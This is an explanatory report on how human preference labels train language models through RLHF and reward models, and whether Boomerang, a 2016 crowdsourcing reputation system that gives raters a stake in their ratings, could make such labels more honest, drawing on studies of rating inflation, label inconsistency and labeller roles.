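# Can Boomerang-style feedback design make human preference labels for AI training more honest?

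## How preference labels are used, and why a labeller might not answer honestly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of their answers. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses, then reports which response is better. This report is called a preference label. Developers collect thousands of labels and use them to train the model to produce more responses like the ones labellers chose. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write a scoring rule, such as explaining a legal letter clearly or writing a decent poem.

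RLHF depends on labellers reporting what they think, and they sometimes have reasons not to. Crowdsourcing platforms, where strangers hire each other for small online jobs and rate each other afterwards, had a similar problem earlier because people gave high ratings they did not mean. Boomerang, a reputation system from 2016, tackled this by giving ratings consequences for the rater, so someone who gives a worker a high rating becomes more likely to get that worker again.

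### From one label to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses one real comparison as its running example. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between answers from different language models. Two models were asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer.

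Each label compares only one pair of responses, but training requires judging a vast number of responses that no person will read. Developers therefore use preference labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any response to any prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labellers first wrote good answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For a set of about 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked four to nine responses at a time. Each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model learned from these. Finally, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted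 the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

RLHF worked well enough that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some newer methods, notably direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the labels. On questions about labellers, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats these methods and RLHF almost entirely alike, since both learn from human preference data.

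To get from comparisons to scores, reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a labeller prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The probability depends only on the gap d between the two scores, and it is one half when they are equal. Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 2 and the Zuma answer at 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 0.73, which means the model predicts that about 73 labellers in 100 would choose Ramaphosa. Training compares this prediction with the actual labels and adjusts the scores to make those labels more probable. A label for the Ramaphosa answer widens the gap a little, while a label for the Zuma answer narrows it with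 a correction about 2.7 times as large (0.73 against 0.27), because the correction is larger when the model gave the label a lower probability.

By the same arithmetic, bad labels can shrink the fitted gap or reverse it. Suppose 73 in 100 labellers prefer the Ramaphosa answer, but one labeller in five then stops reading. If those people choose at random, the share of labels for Ramaphosa falls to 68% and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.78. If they all click the shorter response, which names the wrong president, the share falls to 58% and the gap to 0.34. Once just under a third of the labels come from people who click the shorter response without reading, the reward model scores that response higher.

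The reinforcement learning stage can magnify such differences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the ideal end point of training, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(β × score), with β standing for how hard training pushes towards high scores. Take β = 5 for illustration. A gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 148, and a gap of 0.34 multiplies them by between 5 and 6. This treats a single prompt in isolation. A real reward model carries what it learns from one prompt over to others, so a habit of clicking short responses would cost long responses points in general. (The familiar bias runs the other way: Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, lists a taste for wordiness among the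 biases that pass easily from labels into finished models.)

The standard practice is to pool everyone's labels to train one reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this treats labellers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. But careful labellers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues screened their labellers, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room, and the labellers still agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Disagreement between two labellers is therefore weak evidence that either was careless or insincere.

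### Who gives labels, and where they still matter

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Contracted workers remain the main source of preference labels. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference datasets behind the most popular language models, and specialised data companies organise and instruct these workers on a developer's behalf. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

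A growing part of this workforce has professional training. Platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers who need their judgement to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Much of their work, though, is not preference labelling. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes a writer whose first Mercor project had her write prompts and ideal answers, then list the criteria that made each answer ideal. On her next project she graded chatbot conversations against criteria such as tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

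Chatbot users also give labels, often in passing. ChatGPT has shown some users two responses side by side and asked which they prefer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On the public site Arena, visitors compare answers from competing models. Lambert notes that whether these choices are used for training or only for comparing models depends on the product.

Developers now use two substitutes alongside human labels. One is the automatic check. A program can verify that the primes below 20 add up to 77, or that a piece of code passes its tests, but a request to explain opportunity cost has no definitive answer to check against, a contrast drawn in *Lecture 5* of a course that accompanies Lambert's book. Where such a check exists, developers have good reason to use it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that a program returns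 the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and can't be flattered. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers left out RLHF altogether because a program could check the answer to every prompt they trained on.

The other substitute for a person's opinion is a model's. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used leading language models as its reference judges, citing earlier findings that on some evaluation tasks such models match the rate at which people agree with each other. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, includes an RLHF stage with no new human labels. Its developers took 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset, set aside the labels, and used an existing reward model for all the scoring. This saves money, but the scores still depend on the judgements used to train that reward model, whether or not they were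 honest.

The newsletter Interconnects traces how training recipes have changed, from the single InstructGPT-style pipeline of 2022 and 2023, to a focus on large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2025, to the training and merging of many specialist models in 2026. Preferences have kept a role throughout. Models that learn to reason from checkable tasks still go through large amounts of RLHF, as Lambert writes in the book's chapter on reasoning. Preferences can also be used to choose among answers that have already passed a correctness check. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) ranked responses first by whether they were verifiably correct, then by scores from a type of model that is generally trained on human preference data. Their method beat the standard ones they compared it with.

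In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", and the case for caring about honest labels is strongest in those situations. It is hard to tell how much of the leading companies' training falls into this category. Lambert considers the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public.

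### What can go wrong between opinion and label

Ouyang and colleagues described what their model had learned as the "stated preferences of a specific group of people". A stated preference may differ from a private opinion, which is what a person would say about the thing being judged if their answer had no consequences for them. For example, a labeller comparing the two answers about South Africa might know that Ramaphosa is president. Her private opinion, which she would tell a friend, is that GPT-4's answer is better, despite its unrequested advice about checking sources.

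Suppose she clicks the Zuma answer anyway, because she has heard that the project's reviewers mark down anyone who favours responses with disclaimers. This is a misreport, an answer that knowingly differs from the labeller's private opinion. A colleague clicks the Zuma answer because it is two words long and he wants to get to the next item. His label is low effort, since he never formed an opinion. A third labeller reads both answers with care and chooses the Zuma answer because she believes he is still in office. She has made an honest error, since her label matches her private opinion but that opinion is wrong.

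All three clicks enter the dataset as the same record, but they call for different remedies. Better information would help the labeller who is out of date about South Africa, but not the one who is worried about reviewers. Some of the damage can be repaired statistically after the labels are collected. Liu and colleagues describe versions of the Bradley-Terry model that give each labeller a reliability number, so that an erratic labeller's choices count for less. This works for people who click at random but much less well for misreports, because a labeller who always marks down disclaimers can be perfectly consistent, and a single reliability number can't represent a lean towards one kind of response. Changing labellers' reasons for misreporting seems more promising.

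### Rules under which honesty pays

Economists call a set of rules incentive-compatible if people do best by answering truthfully. The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a lamp is worth 100 dollars to Ana. If the highest rival bid is 80, an honest bid of 100 wins her the lamp for 80, a gain of 20. Lowering her bid to 90 would change nothing, since she would still pay 80, and lowering it to 70 would lose her the lamp. If the highest rival bid is 120, she gains nothing by bidding honestly, but she could win only by overbidding and paying 120 for a lamp worth 100 to her. Whatever the others bid, she can't do better than bidding what the lamp is worth to her.

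In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, by contrast, the winner pays her own bid. Ana can never gain anything from an honest bid of 100, so she has to bid less and guess how much less. She values the lamp the same in both auctions, and whether she reports that value depends only on the payment rule.

The second-price rule works because Ana knows what the lamp is worth to her and, if she wins, takes it home and pays for it, so a false bid can only hurt her. A labeller paid a fixed fee per comparison, however, is usually judging an answer to somebody else's question (the InstructGPT labellers had to infer what the original user wanted), and she gets nothing out of the better response. She gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth, and reading both responses properly takes time she could spend on the next item. If the project adds reviewers who can mark her down, she has a reason to think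 harder, though mainly about what the reviewers will say. Researchers have also proposed paying people according to how their answers compare with other people's, an approach known as peer prediction, but many of those rules make honesty the best policy only if the other participants are honest too.

Boomerang gave raters a stake in their ratings. A person who overrated a poor worker risked getting that worker again, and in the experiments people's ratings of each other moved closer to their private opinions. But those raters were judging people they might have to work with again, whereas a labeller judges a machine's answer and normally never sees it again. For the same design to work on preference labels, the labeller would have to face a later consequence that she would like less if she had misreported.

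## Boomerang: how it works and what its experiments found

People on crowdsourcing platforms often think worse of each other than their ratings suggest. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2016) note in *Boomerang* that on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large platform for small online jobs, workers' acceptance rates are often above 97% whatever the quality of their work. Requesters, the people and firms that post tasks, form detailed opinions about which workers they would rather avoid, but many never reject even terrible work because they don't want to deal with complaints. Economists call the resulting upward drift in scores reputation inflation, and Boomerang was an attempt to stop it.

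### Why ratings drift upwards

The most detailed evidence comes from a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) found that the share of contracts there with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. An early version of the paper, from 2015, was one of the sources for Boomerang.

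Ratings might have risen because freelancers got better, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written reviews. They fitted a statistical model to early reviews to predict star ratings from the wording, then applied it to later ones. Between 2006 and 2016 the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the model predicted only 4.25 from the wording of the 2016 reviews. By this estimate, lower standards accounted for about two thirds of the rise. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

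For a time the platform also asked employers for a private rating, which neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the person again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Employers almost never praised a freelancer privately and criticized them publicly. The inflated public ratings look like misreports in the strict sense, since the same employers answered differently when less depended on their answer.

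Filippas and colleagues explain the choice with a simple model. An employer who has received bad work gets some benefit b from telling the truth. A bad rating also lowers the freelancer's future pay by an amount Δw, and the employer feels a fraction c of that harm, whether as guilt, as angry messages or as a loss of future cooperation. She gives a false good rating when

b ≤ c × Δw

The size of Δw depends on what other employers do. Suppose half of all freelancers are good and deliver successful work 80% of the time, the other half succeed 20% of the time, and a successful job is worth 1 to the employer. If everyone rates honestly, the model's formula implies that a bad rating costs a freelancer 0.36 in pay on the next job. If nearly everyone covers up bad work, a good rating is weak evidence of skill, and the penalty for a bad one falls to 0.18. Employers are therefore most tempted to lie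 when other employers' ratings are trustworthy, which makes an honest system hard to sustain.

In March 2015 the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings on freelancers' profiles. It updated them only after every five new ratings, so freelancers generally couldn't work out who had given which score. The private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews barely changed. In the simplest estimate, the gap between the two widened by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, a small amount, but it kept growing in the following months. Publishing the averages should have made no difference if employers had feared only retaliation. Filippas and colleagues conclude that much of the pressure comes from employers' reluctance to harm the person they are rating, which anonymity does little to reduce.

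In terms of their model, Boomerang leaves the guilt where it is and tries to raise b, the benefit of telling the truth.

### How a rating comes back to the rater

Boomerang ran on Daemo, an open-source crowdsourcing platform that a Stanford research group built with the help of crowd workers. Requesters and workers rated each other on a three-point scale: a check-minus for below expectations, a check for meeting them and a check-plus for exceeding them. Internally, these ratings counted as 1, 2 and 3. The designers had started with a five-point scale, but workers told them that a choice between "bury", "keep" and "love" would be clearer.

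When a requester posts a new project, Boomerang first opens it only to workers with a check-plus, who may finish all of it before anyone else can see it. If they lose interest, Boomerang opens the project to workers with a check, and eventually to those with a check-minus. A requester who gives a mediocre worker a check-plus out of kindness therefore gives that worker early access to her next project.

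To decide when the favoured workers have lost interest, Boomerang compares their current pace with their best pace so far:

utilisation = tasks completed in the latest time window / most tasks completed in any earlier window of the same length since the project last opened to more workers

When this ratio falls to a preset level, such as 0.3, Boomerang gives more workers access by lowering the entry threshold to the next-highest average rating among people who have worked for this requester. The measurement then starts again. For example, if the window is ten minutes long and the check-plus workers completed 40 tasks in their busiest ten minutes, the project stays with them until they slow to 12 tasks in ten minutes.

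If the requester has never rated a worker, Boomerang uses that worker's average rating from all requesters. Newcomers start at 1.99, just below a check, so that one bad early rating doesn't shut them out. Recent ratings count more than old ones, so people can recover from a run of bad ratings.

Workers get a different reward for rating honestly: a feed of available tasks sorted by their own ratings. Boomerang puts tasks from requesters a worker rated check-plus at the top and tasks from those she rated check-minus at the bottom. Other workers' ratings break ties and fill in for requesters she hasn't rated. The designers had considered financial incentives, such as raising the pay on tasks a worker rated highly or letting her bet her earnings on whether other workers would agree with her. They chose the feed because workers told them that finding good tasks quickly was a major need.

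Boomerang also deals with rejections, where a requester refuses to pay for submitted work. It shows each worker an estimate of how often a given requester rejects work from people with similar reputation scores. To produce the estimate, Boomerang divides the range of scores into six equal bands. It then combines the requester's history of rejecting that worker with their history of rejecting others in her band, giving more weight to her own. A requester who accepts everything from low-rated workers will attract more of them, including people looking for easy money, and one who often rejects good work will drive good workers away. These effects depend on whether workers pay attention to the estimates when choosing tasks.

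### Did ratings move closer to private opinions?

Gaikwad and colleagues ran four experiments, two of which tested ratings. They did not try to prove mathematically that honesty would always be a user's best policy, because they thought real platforms were too complicated for such a proof.

The first experiment involved 35 requesters, mostly academics. The researchers had already paid 21 Mechanical Turk workers of varied quality to do three tasks: summarise a video, extract facts from a webpage and classify a webpage's viewpoint. For each task, a requester rated seven workers on their results. In the control group, ratings had no effect on who did the next task. In the Boomerang group, a top rating doubled a worker's baseline chance of being selected for the next task and a bottom rating halved it, so a top-rated worker was about four times as likely to return as a bottom-rated one. This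 simulated the staged release of tasks, since nobody posted live projects.

To find out what requesters really thought, the researchers then showed them ten sets of three workers and asked who was best in each. The answers had no consequences. The researchers used each requester's earlier ratings to predict her ten choices, and scored the ratings by the expected number of correct predictions. If two workers tied for the highest rating in a set, the prediction was worth at most half a point, and a three-way tie was worth a third. Random guessing scores 3.3 out of 10.

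Ratings scored 4.6 in the Boomerang group and 3.9 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Boomerang requesters also rated much less generously, giving an average of 8.7 top ratings out of 21, compared with 15.2 in the control group. They gave more middle ratings (7.6 versus 3.1) and more bottom ratings (4.6 versus 2.6).

The second experiment reversed the roles and had workers do the rating. The researchers recruited 42 experienced workers from Mechanical Turk and paid them 10 dollars for roughly an hour. They copied more than fifty real tasks onto Daemo, divided them among seven requesters, and asked each worker to complete and rate two tasks from each requester. Workers expected a second phase, in which they would have 15 minutes to find and complete the best tasks in a much larger set. In the Boomerang group, the feed rearranged itself as workers rated, so they could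 expect accurate ratings to give them a head start. After the ratings, workers made ten choices among sets of three requesters. The researchers then told them that they could skip the second phase and still receive full pay.

Here the control ratings scored 4.5 and the Boomerang ratings 5.6, although top ratings fell only from 3.5 to 3.0 out of seven.

| Experiment | Score by guessing | Control | Boomerang | Average top ratings, control | Average top ratings, Boomerang |
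| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 requesters rating workers | 3.3 of 10 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 15.2 of 21 | 8.7 of 21 |
| 42 workers rating requesters | 3.3 of 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 3.5 of 7 | 3.0 of 7 |

The two gains are similar in size but probably have different causes, because ties pull the score towards 3.3. A requester with the control group's average mix of ratings would rate one worker above the other two in only about one in six random sets of three. Even if her choices never contradicted her ratings, she would score only about 5.2. With the Boomerang group's mix of ratings, equally consistent choices would score about 7.3. Both groups of requesters got roughly 30% of the way from the score for guessing to these maximums.

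For the workers, the ceilings are closer together, at about 7.2 and 7.8. The control group again got about 30% of the way to its ceiling, but the Boomerang group got about 50%. These rough calculations from group averages suggest that Boomerang mainly got requesters to record differences they would otherwise have hidden by giving many workers top ratings, while the workers' ratings became both more accurate and a little more spread out. Workers with something to gain may have been more honest, or they may have thought harder about which requesters they liked, and the score doesn't show which.

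### How much the rating experiments can bear

The two groups also saw different rating labels. Control participants chose between "I like this", "Default" and "I don't like this". Boomerang requesters chose between "Like", "Same" and "Bury", each followed by an explanation of what would happen, such as the worker doing "a lot of my work". These labels make the stake clear, but they also give the three levels a more concrete meaning, and concrete wording can change ratings without any stake. *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports a randomised trial on a live online labour market in which rewording the scale alone cut the share of top ratings from 80.6% to less than 36%. That drop is at least as large as the one among Boomerang's requesters. Neither Boomerang experiment included a third group that saw the new wording without the consequences,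 which would have shown how much of the effect came from each.

Another problem is that people in the Boomerang group might have made the forced choices more carefully than the control group did, if they suspected that these choices would also affect them later. Gaikwad and colleagues compared how often each group picked the more popular option when facing the same pairs and found no significant difference. They also had neutral judges make the same choices without knowing who had chosen what, and the two groups agreed with the judges at similar rates, 62% and 65%. Both results are reassuring, although the first test used only 15 pairs and could easily have missed a modest difference. In the requester experiment, Boomerang requesters were also more likely to see repeated work from people they had rated highly, so they sometimes had different evidence from the control group when they made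 their final choices.

Gaikwad and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation is that participants had no long-term stake in Daemo. They argue that this makes their estimates conservative, since people who depended on the platform would care more about their future partners. That is plausible, but other features of the experiments would tend to make the estimates too high. The interface explained the consequence of a rating as participants gave it, and the consequence followed within the session. On a working platform, a requester might wait weeks before her next project and might stop reading the explanations. The researchers also mention that novelty could have inflated the effect.

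Boomerang's designers also expected some people to ignore the incentive altogether. A requester with hundreds of submissions has little time to rate them all, so the deployed version of Daemo asked for ratings of only five to ten randomly chosen workers per task.

### The two experiments on rejection

The third experiment tested whether requesters would judge work more accurately if they knew workers could see their rejection rates. Twelve requesters reviewed answers to 24 tasks in which workers had turned a series of search queries into a descriptive title. The researchers had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Requesters who had read an explanation of Boomerang's rejection rates made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 66% in the control group.

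This result is fragile because it comes from only twelve people, and it measures something different from the rating experiments. A requester who wrongly accepts a bad title may be lying to avoid a complaint, or she may not have read it properly. The researchers compared requesters' decisions with their own marking and didn't measure requesters' private opinions, so greater accuracy could have come entirely from greater effort. Greater effort would still be useful to a platform, but the result is weaker evidence about honesty.

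The fourth experiment tested whether workers would avoid requesters who rejected a lot of work. Forty workers had 15 minutes to earn as much as they could, with a bonus equal to their earnings on accepted tasks. They chose from more than fifty tasks by 14 requesters, to whom the researchers had randomly assigned low (0–3%), medium (10–20%) or high (40–60%) rejection rates. Of the 180 tasks they completed, 75% came from requesters with low rates, 11% from those with medium rates and 14% from those with high rates. So requesters who rejected a lot of work did risk losing workers, at least when workers' pay depended on acceptance. But workers did not avoid high rates any more than medium ones, which suggests that they looked for requesters who almost never rejected work and cared less about differences among the others.

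### What happened next

There appears to be no published replication of the rating experiments, and Garg and Johari wrote that Boomerang's approach "has not yet been widely adopted". *The Daemo Crowdsourcing Marketplace* (Gaikwad, Whiting and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers had used Daemo to build SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia articles. By 2021, the slides for a university course, *Systems Considerations of Crowdsourcing Platforms*, listed Daemo as defunct. The slides cite workers' complaints about a lack of recognition and a mismatch between academic goals and their own. Nobody found out whether Boomerang's effect would last through months of ordinary use.

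*Crowd Guilds*, by Whiting, Gamage and colleagues, is the closest thing to a follow-up. It describes a two-week experiment on Daemo with 300 workers from Mechanical Turk. The design was modelled on medieval craft guilds, which certified their own members. Workers reviewed random samples of each other's work on a four-point scale, without knowing whose work it was. In the guild group, the average of a worker's recent reviews determined their public level, and the platform recommended higher pay for higher levels. Normally, only people one level above a worker could review them. Workers in the control group also reviewed each other, but the reviews had no effect and the workers being reviewed never saw them.

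Reviews in the guild group averaged 2.5 out of 4, compared with 3.0 in the control group. They also seemed to match the quality of the work more closely. The correlation between a worker's average review and her accuracy on tasks with known answers was 0.36 in the guild group and 0.18 in the control group. Only the guild group's correlation was statistically significant. But with around a hundred workers in each group, the difference between the correlations could well be chance, so this finding is less certain than the lower average.

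The result is also surprising, because a bad review in a guild could lower a colleague's status and pay without getting the reviewer better colleagues. Going by the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, reviews should have become kinder once they had consequences for the person reviewed. The guilds might have differed because reviewers didn't know whom they were judging, other members could review their reviews, and they had their own rank to protect. One worker complained that people were "overly judgmental in order to show that they deserve to be in Level 2". If that worker was right, some of the stricter reviews were harsher than the reviewers' real opinions. A fall in average ratings is therefore poor evidence of honesty on its own, and Boomerang's comparison with private choices was a better test.

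### Boomerang's test of honesty looks like a preference label

To discover people's private opinions in that test, Gaikwad and colleagues had them choose the best of three options. The format they trusted to reveal the truth is thus almost the same as the choice between two options that RLHF labellers already make.

A labeller who must choose the better of two responses can't avoid an awkward judgement by rating both excellent. The scores suggest that Boomerang's requesters improved mainly by breaking ties. If so, much of that improvement would not carry over to plain two-way labels, which have no ties.

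Graded labels are more prone to bunching at one end of the scale. Some labelling projects ask how much better one response is, or ask for a separate score for each. A labeller can then call every difference slight, or give nearly everything six out of seven, much as employers give freelancers five stars. A consequence that discourages bunching might well help here, though the usual cause of bunching may be weaker. Filippas and colleagues expect little inflation when people rate products such as films, because a bad rating harms nobody the rater has dealt with. In that respect, a chatbot's response is more like a film than a freelancer.

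Two-way labels can still be dishonest, since a forced choice keeps a labeller from inflating a score but not from choosing the wrong side. Participants in the Boomerang experiments had little reason to lie in their forced choices because nothing depended on the answers. The labeller who picks the Zuma answer to please her reviewers also makes a forced choice, but she expects it to affect her standing on the project.

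### The five conditions the design relies on

Giving people a stake in their answers does not always make the answers more truthful. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. They told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and told the rest only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences. The two groups behaved differently on almost every measure, including how they used the like button and how long they listened.

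Participants also adjusted their behavior to what they believed about the algorithm. Those told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported similar tactics on real platforms, and some said they ignored things they liked so that the platform wouldn't show them too many more. These people had clear opinions and a stake in the outcome, but they were still better off hiding an opinion. Boomerang avoids this problem as long as a requester who likes a worker's output wants more of it.

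For a rebound, meaning a design in which a rating changes what the rater later receives or has access to, to make ratings more honest in the way Boomerang intends, five things have to be true:

1. The rater holds an opinion. Boomerang's participants had seen the work or done the tasks before they rated anyone. A rebound can give people a reason to look more carefully, but it can't bring out a view they never formed, and this is less certain for labellers comparing two unfamiliar answers.
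2. Something pushes the report away from that opinion. On labour platforms it is mostly guilt and the wish to avoid complaints. Where people already say what they think, a rebound has no misreports to correct and might introduce some.
3. The rater will meet the thing rated again. A requester with a single project loses nothing by overrating a worker she will never hire again, and a worker has little reason to rate a requester who may never post another task.
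4. Honesty gives the rater the better future. A requester who tells the truth gets more work from people she thinks are good. The music listeners who expected a single like to flood their recommendations had the opposite incentive.
5. The rater stays long enough to notice. Gaikwad and colleagues suspect that such designs work better the sooner the consequence arrives. In their own experiments it arrived within the session, or participants believed it was about to, while on a real platform a requester would have to wait until she next posted a task.

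## What counts as an honest preference label

A rebound works only if raters have opinions, but a labeller comparing two answers to a stranger's question may have no view about which is better. Even if she has one, it may not be the view the project is meant to collect.

### Whose opinion does the project want?

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles that labellers can play. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn a fact (whether a dosage is right) or a community's view (whether a word is offensive). In the authority role, they represent the public, somewhat like a small legislature, so the designers have reason to follow the labellers' verdict even when they disagree with it.

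Suppose a user asks why her sourdough came out flat. One response sympathises, tells her that everyone bakes a few bad loaves, and explains that her starter was probably too cold. The other gives only the explanation. A labeller prefers the warmer response, but the project's guidelines favour terse ones. The real guidelines published in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, lean the same way. They describe a perfectly helpful response as "to the point without any unnecessary information".

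Under extension, the labeller is asked which response the project's designers would choose. She knows they would choose the terse one, so the honest label favours it. If she picks the warm response because she likes it, she misreports her view of what they want.

Under authority, her own preference is what counts, so the honest label is the warm response. She would be misreporting if she deferred to the guidelines instead.

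When her label serves as evidence, the right choice depends on what the designers want to know and why they recruited her. If they want to know which diagnosis of the loaf is correct, the two responses tie, and her liking for warmth is irrelevant. If they want to know what home bakers prefer and recruited her as part of a representative sample, she should report her own taste. But if they hired her as a good judge of other people's tastes, she should choose the response she thinks most home bakers would prefer, which could be either one.

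Coyne recommends extension for questions of tone, since they have no correct answer and a company has some right to decide how its product talks. He adds that labellers may know things about customers' tastes that designers don't, which would justify mixing in some of the evidence role.

Labellers often can't tell which role they are in. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's instructions asked for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs without making clear whose standard applied. He suspects that such vagueness explains some of the disagreement between labellers. In its early RLHF work, Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but it also kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which let the designers' views influence the labels.

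Whether an incentive improves the labels depends on the labeller's role. If the rebound gave the sourdough labeller more of whatever she chose, she would lean towards the warm response. That would make her labels better if the project wanted her own taste, but worse if it wanted her reading of the guidelines.

Labellers' stated reasons don't settle which opinion they reported. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, researchers used a language model to sort the reasons labellers gave for their choices. About 90% mentioned factors close to the project's own criteria and only 6% mentioned style. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance had worked. It may have, but labellers who know the guidelines also know which reasons to write down, and someone who chose a response for its warmth could easily call it "more complete".

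### People can answer without having an opinion

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and far fewer would do so if the survey offered a "don't know" option.

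Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data contain many non-attitudes. They also describe constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. These carry some information about what a person cares about, but the answer may change with the wording or the day. Neither is a misreport, because the labeller had no settled opinion for the answer to contradict. Both can also come from careful labellers, since someone can read two responses closely and still not care which is better.

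The researchers looked for such answers in cases where one person had scored the same or nearly the same material twice. In PRISM, the dataset that includes the South African example, 136 of 683 these pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion or carelessness, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. One participant scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

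These cases show that non-attitudes occur in preference data, but they are little evidence of how common non-attitudes are. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, and about 80% of the original 683 pairs stayed within 15 points. A changed score may also leave the choice unchanged, since a response that falls from 87 to 54 may still outscore the alternative. PRISM's participants were comparing several models' answers, so a greeting's score may have depended partly on the answers shown beside it.

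The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, though this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts. Leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of people also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. That could be right, but someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency may therefore select strict people as well as people with firm opinions.

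### Asking again three days later

The most direct evidence on choices between two responses comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants took questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared a response that drew on personal information about them with one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons that gap could be chance.

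There are two quite different ways to read the 68%. Suppose people have a fixed opinion on a share s of comparisons and toss a coin on the rest. They will then repeat their answer this often:

s + (1 − s)/2

For this to equal 68%, s must be 36%, so nearly two thirds of the answers would be coin tosses. But suppose instead that people lean one way on every comparison and follow that lean with probability p each time. They then repeat themselves this often:

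p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 68% when p is 80%. In that case every label carries some information, and collecting more labels would reveal the lean. Both calculations ignore second answers of "about the same", which also counted as changes. Two rounds of answers fit both accounts equally well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one response in 75% of contexts may have a real, if weak, preference.

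Either way, instability would complicate a Boomerang-style experiment on labels. Gaikwad and colleagues tested ratings against later choices that had no consequences. If labellers change their minds on a third of comparisons without any pressure, even honest labels would match such choices only about two thirds of the time. The experiment would need a control group that answered twice with nothing at stake, to measure how often answers change anyway.

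### Swapped choices that few people noticed

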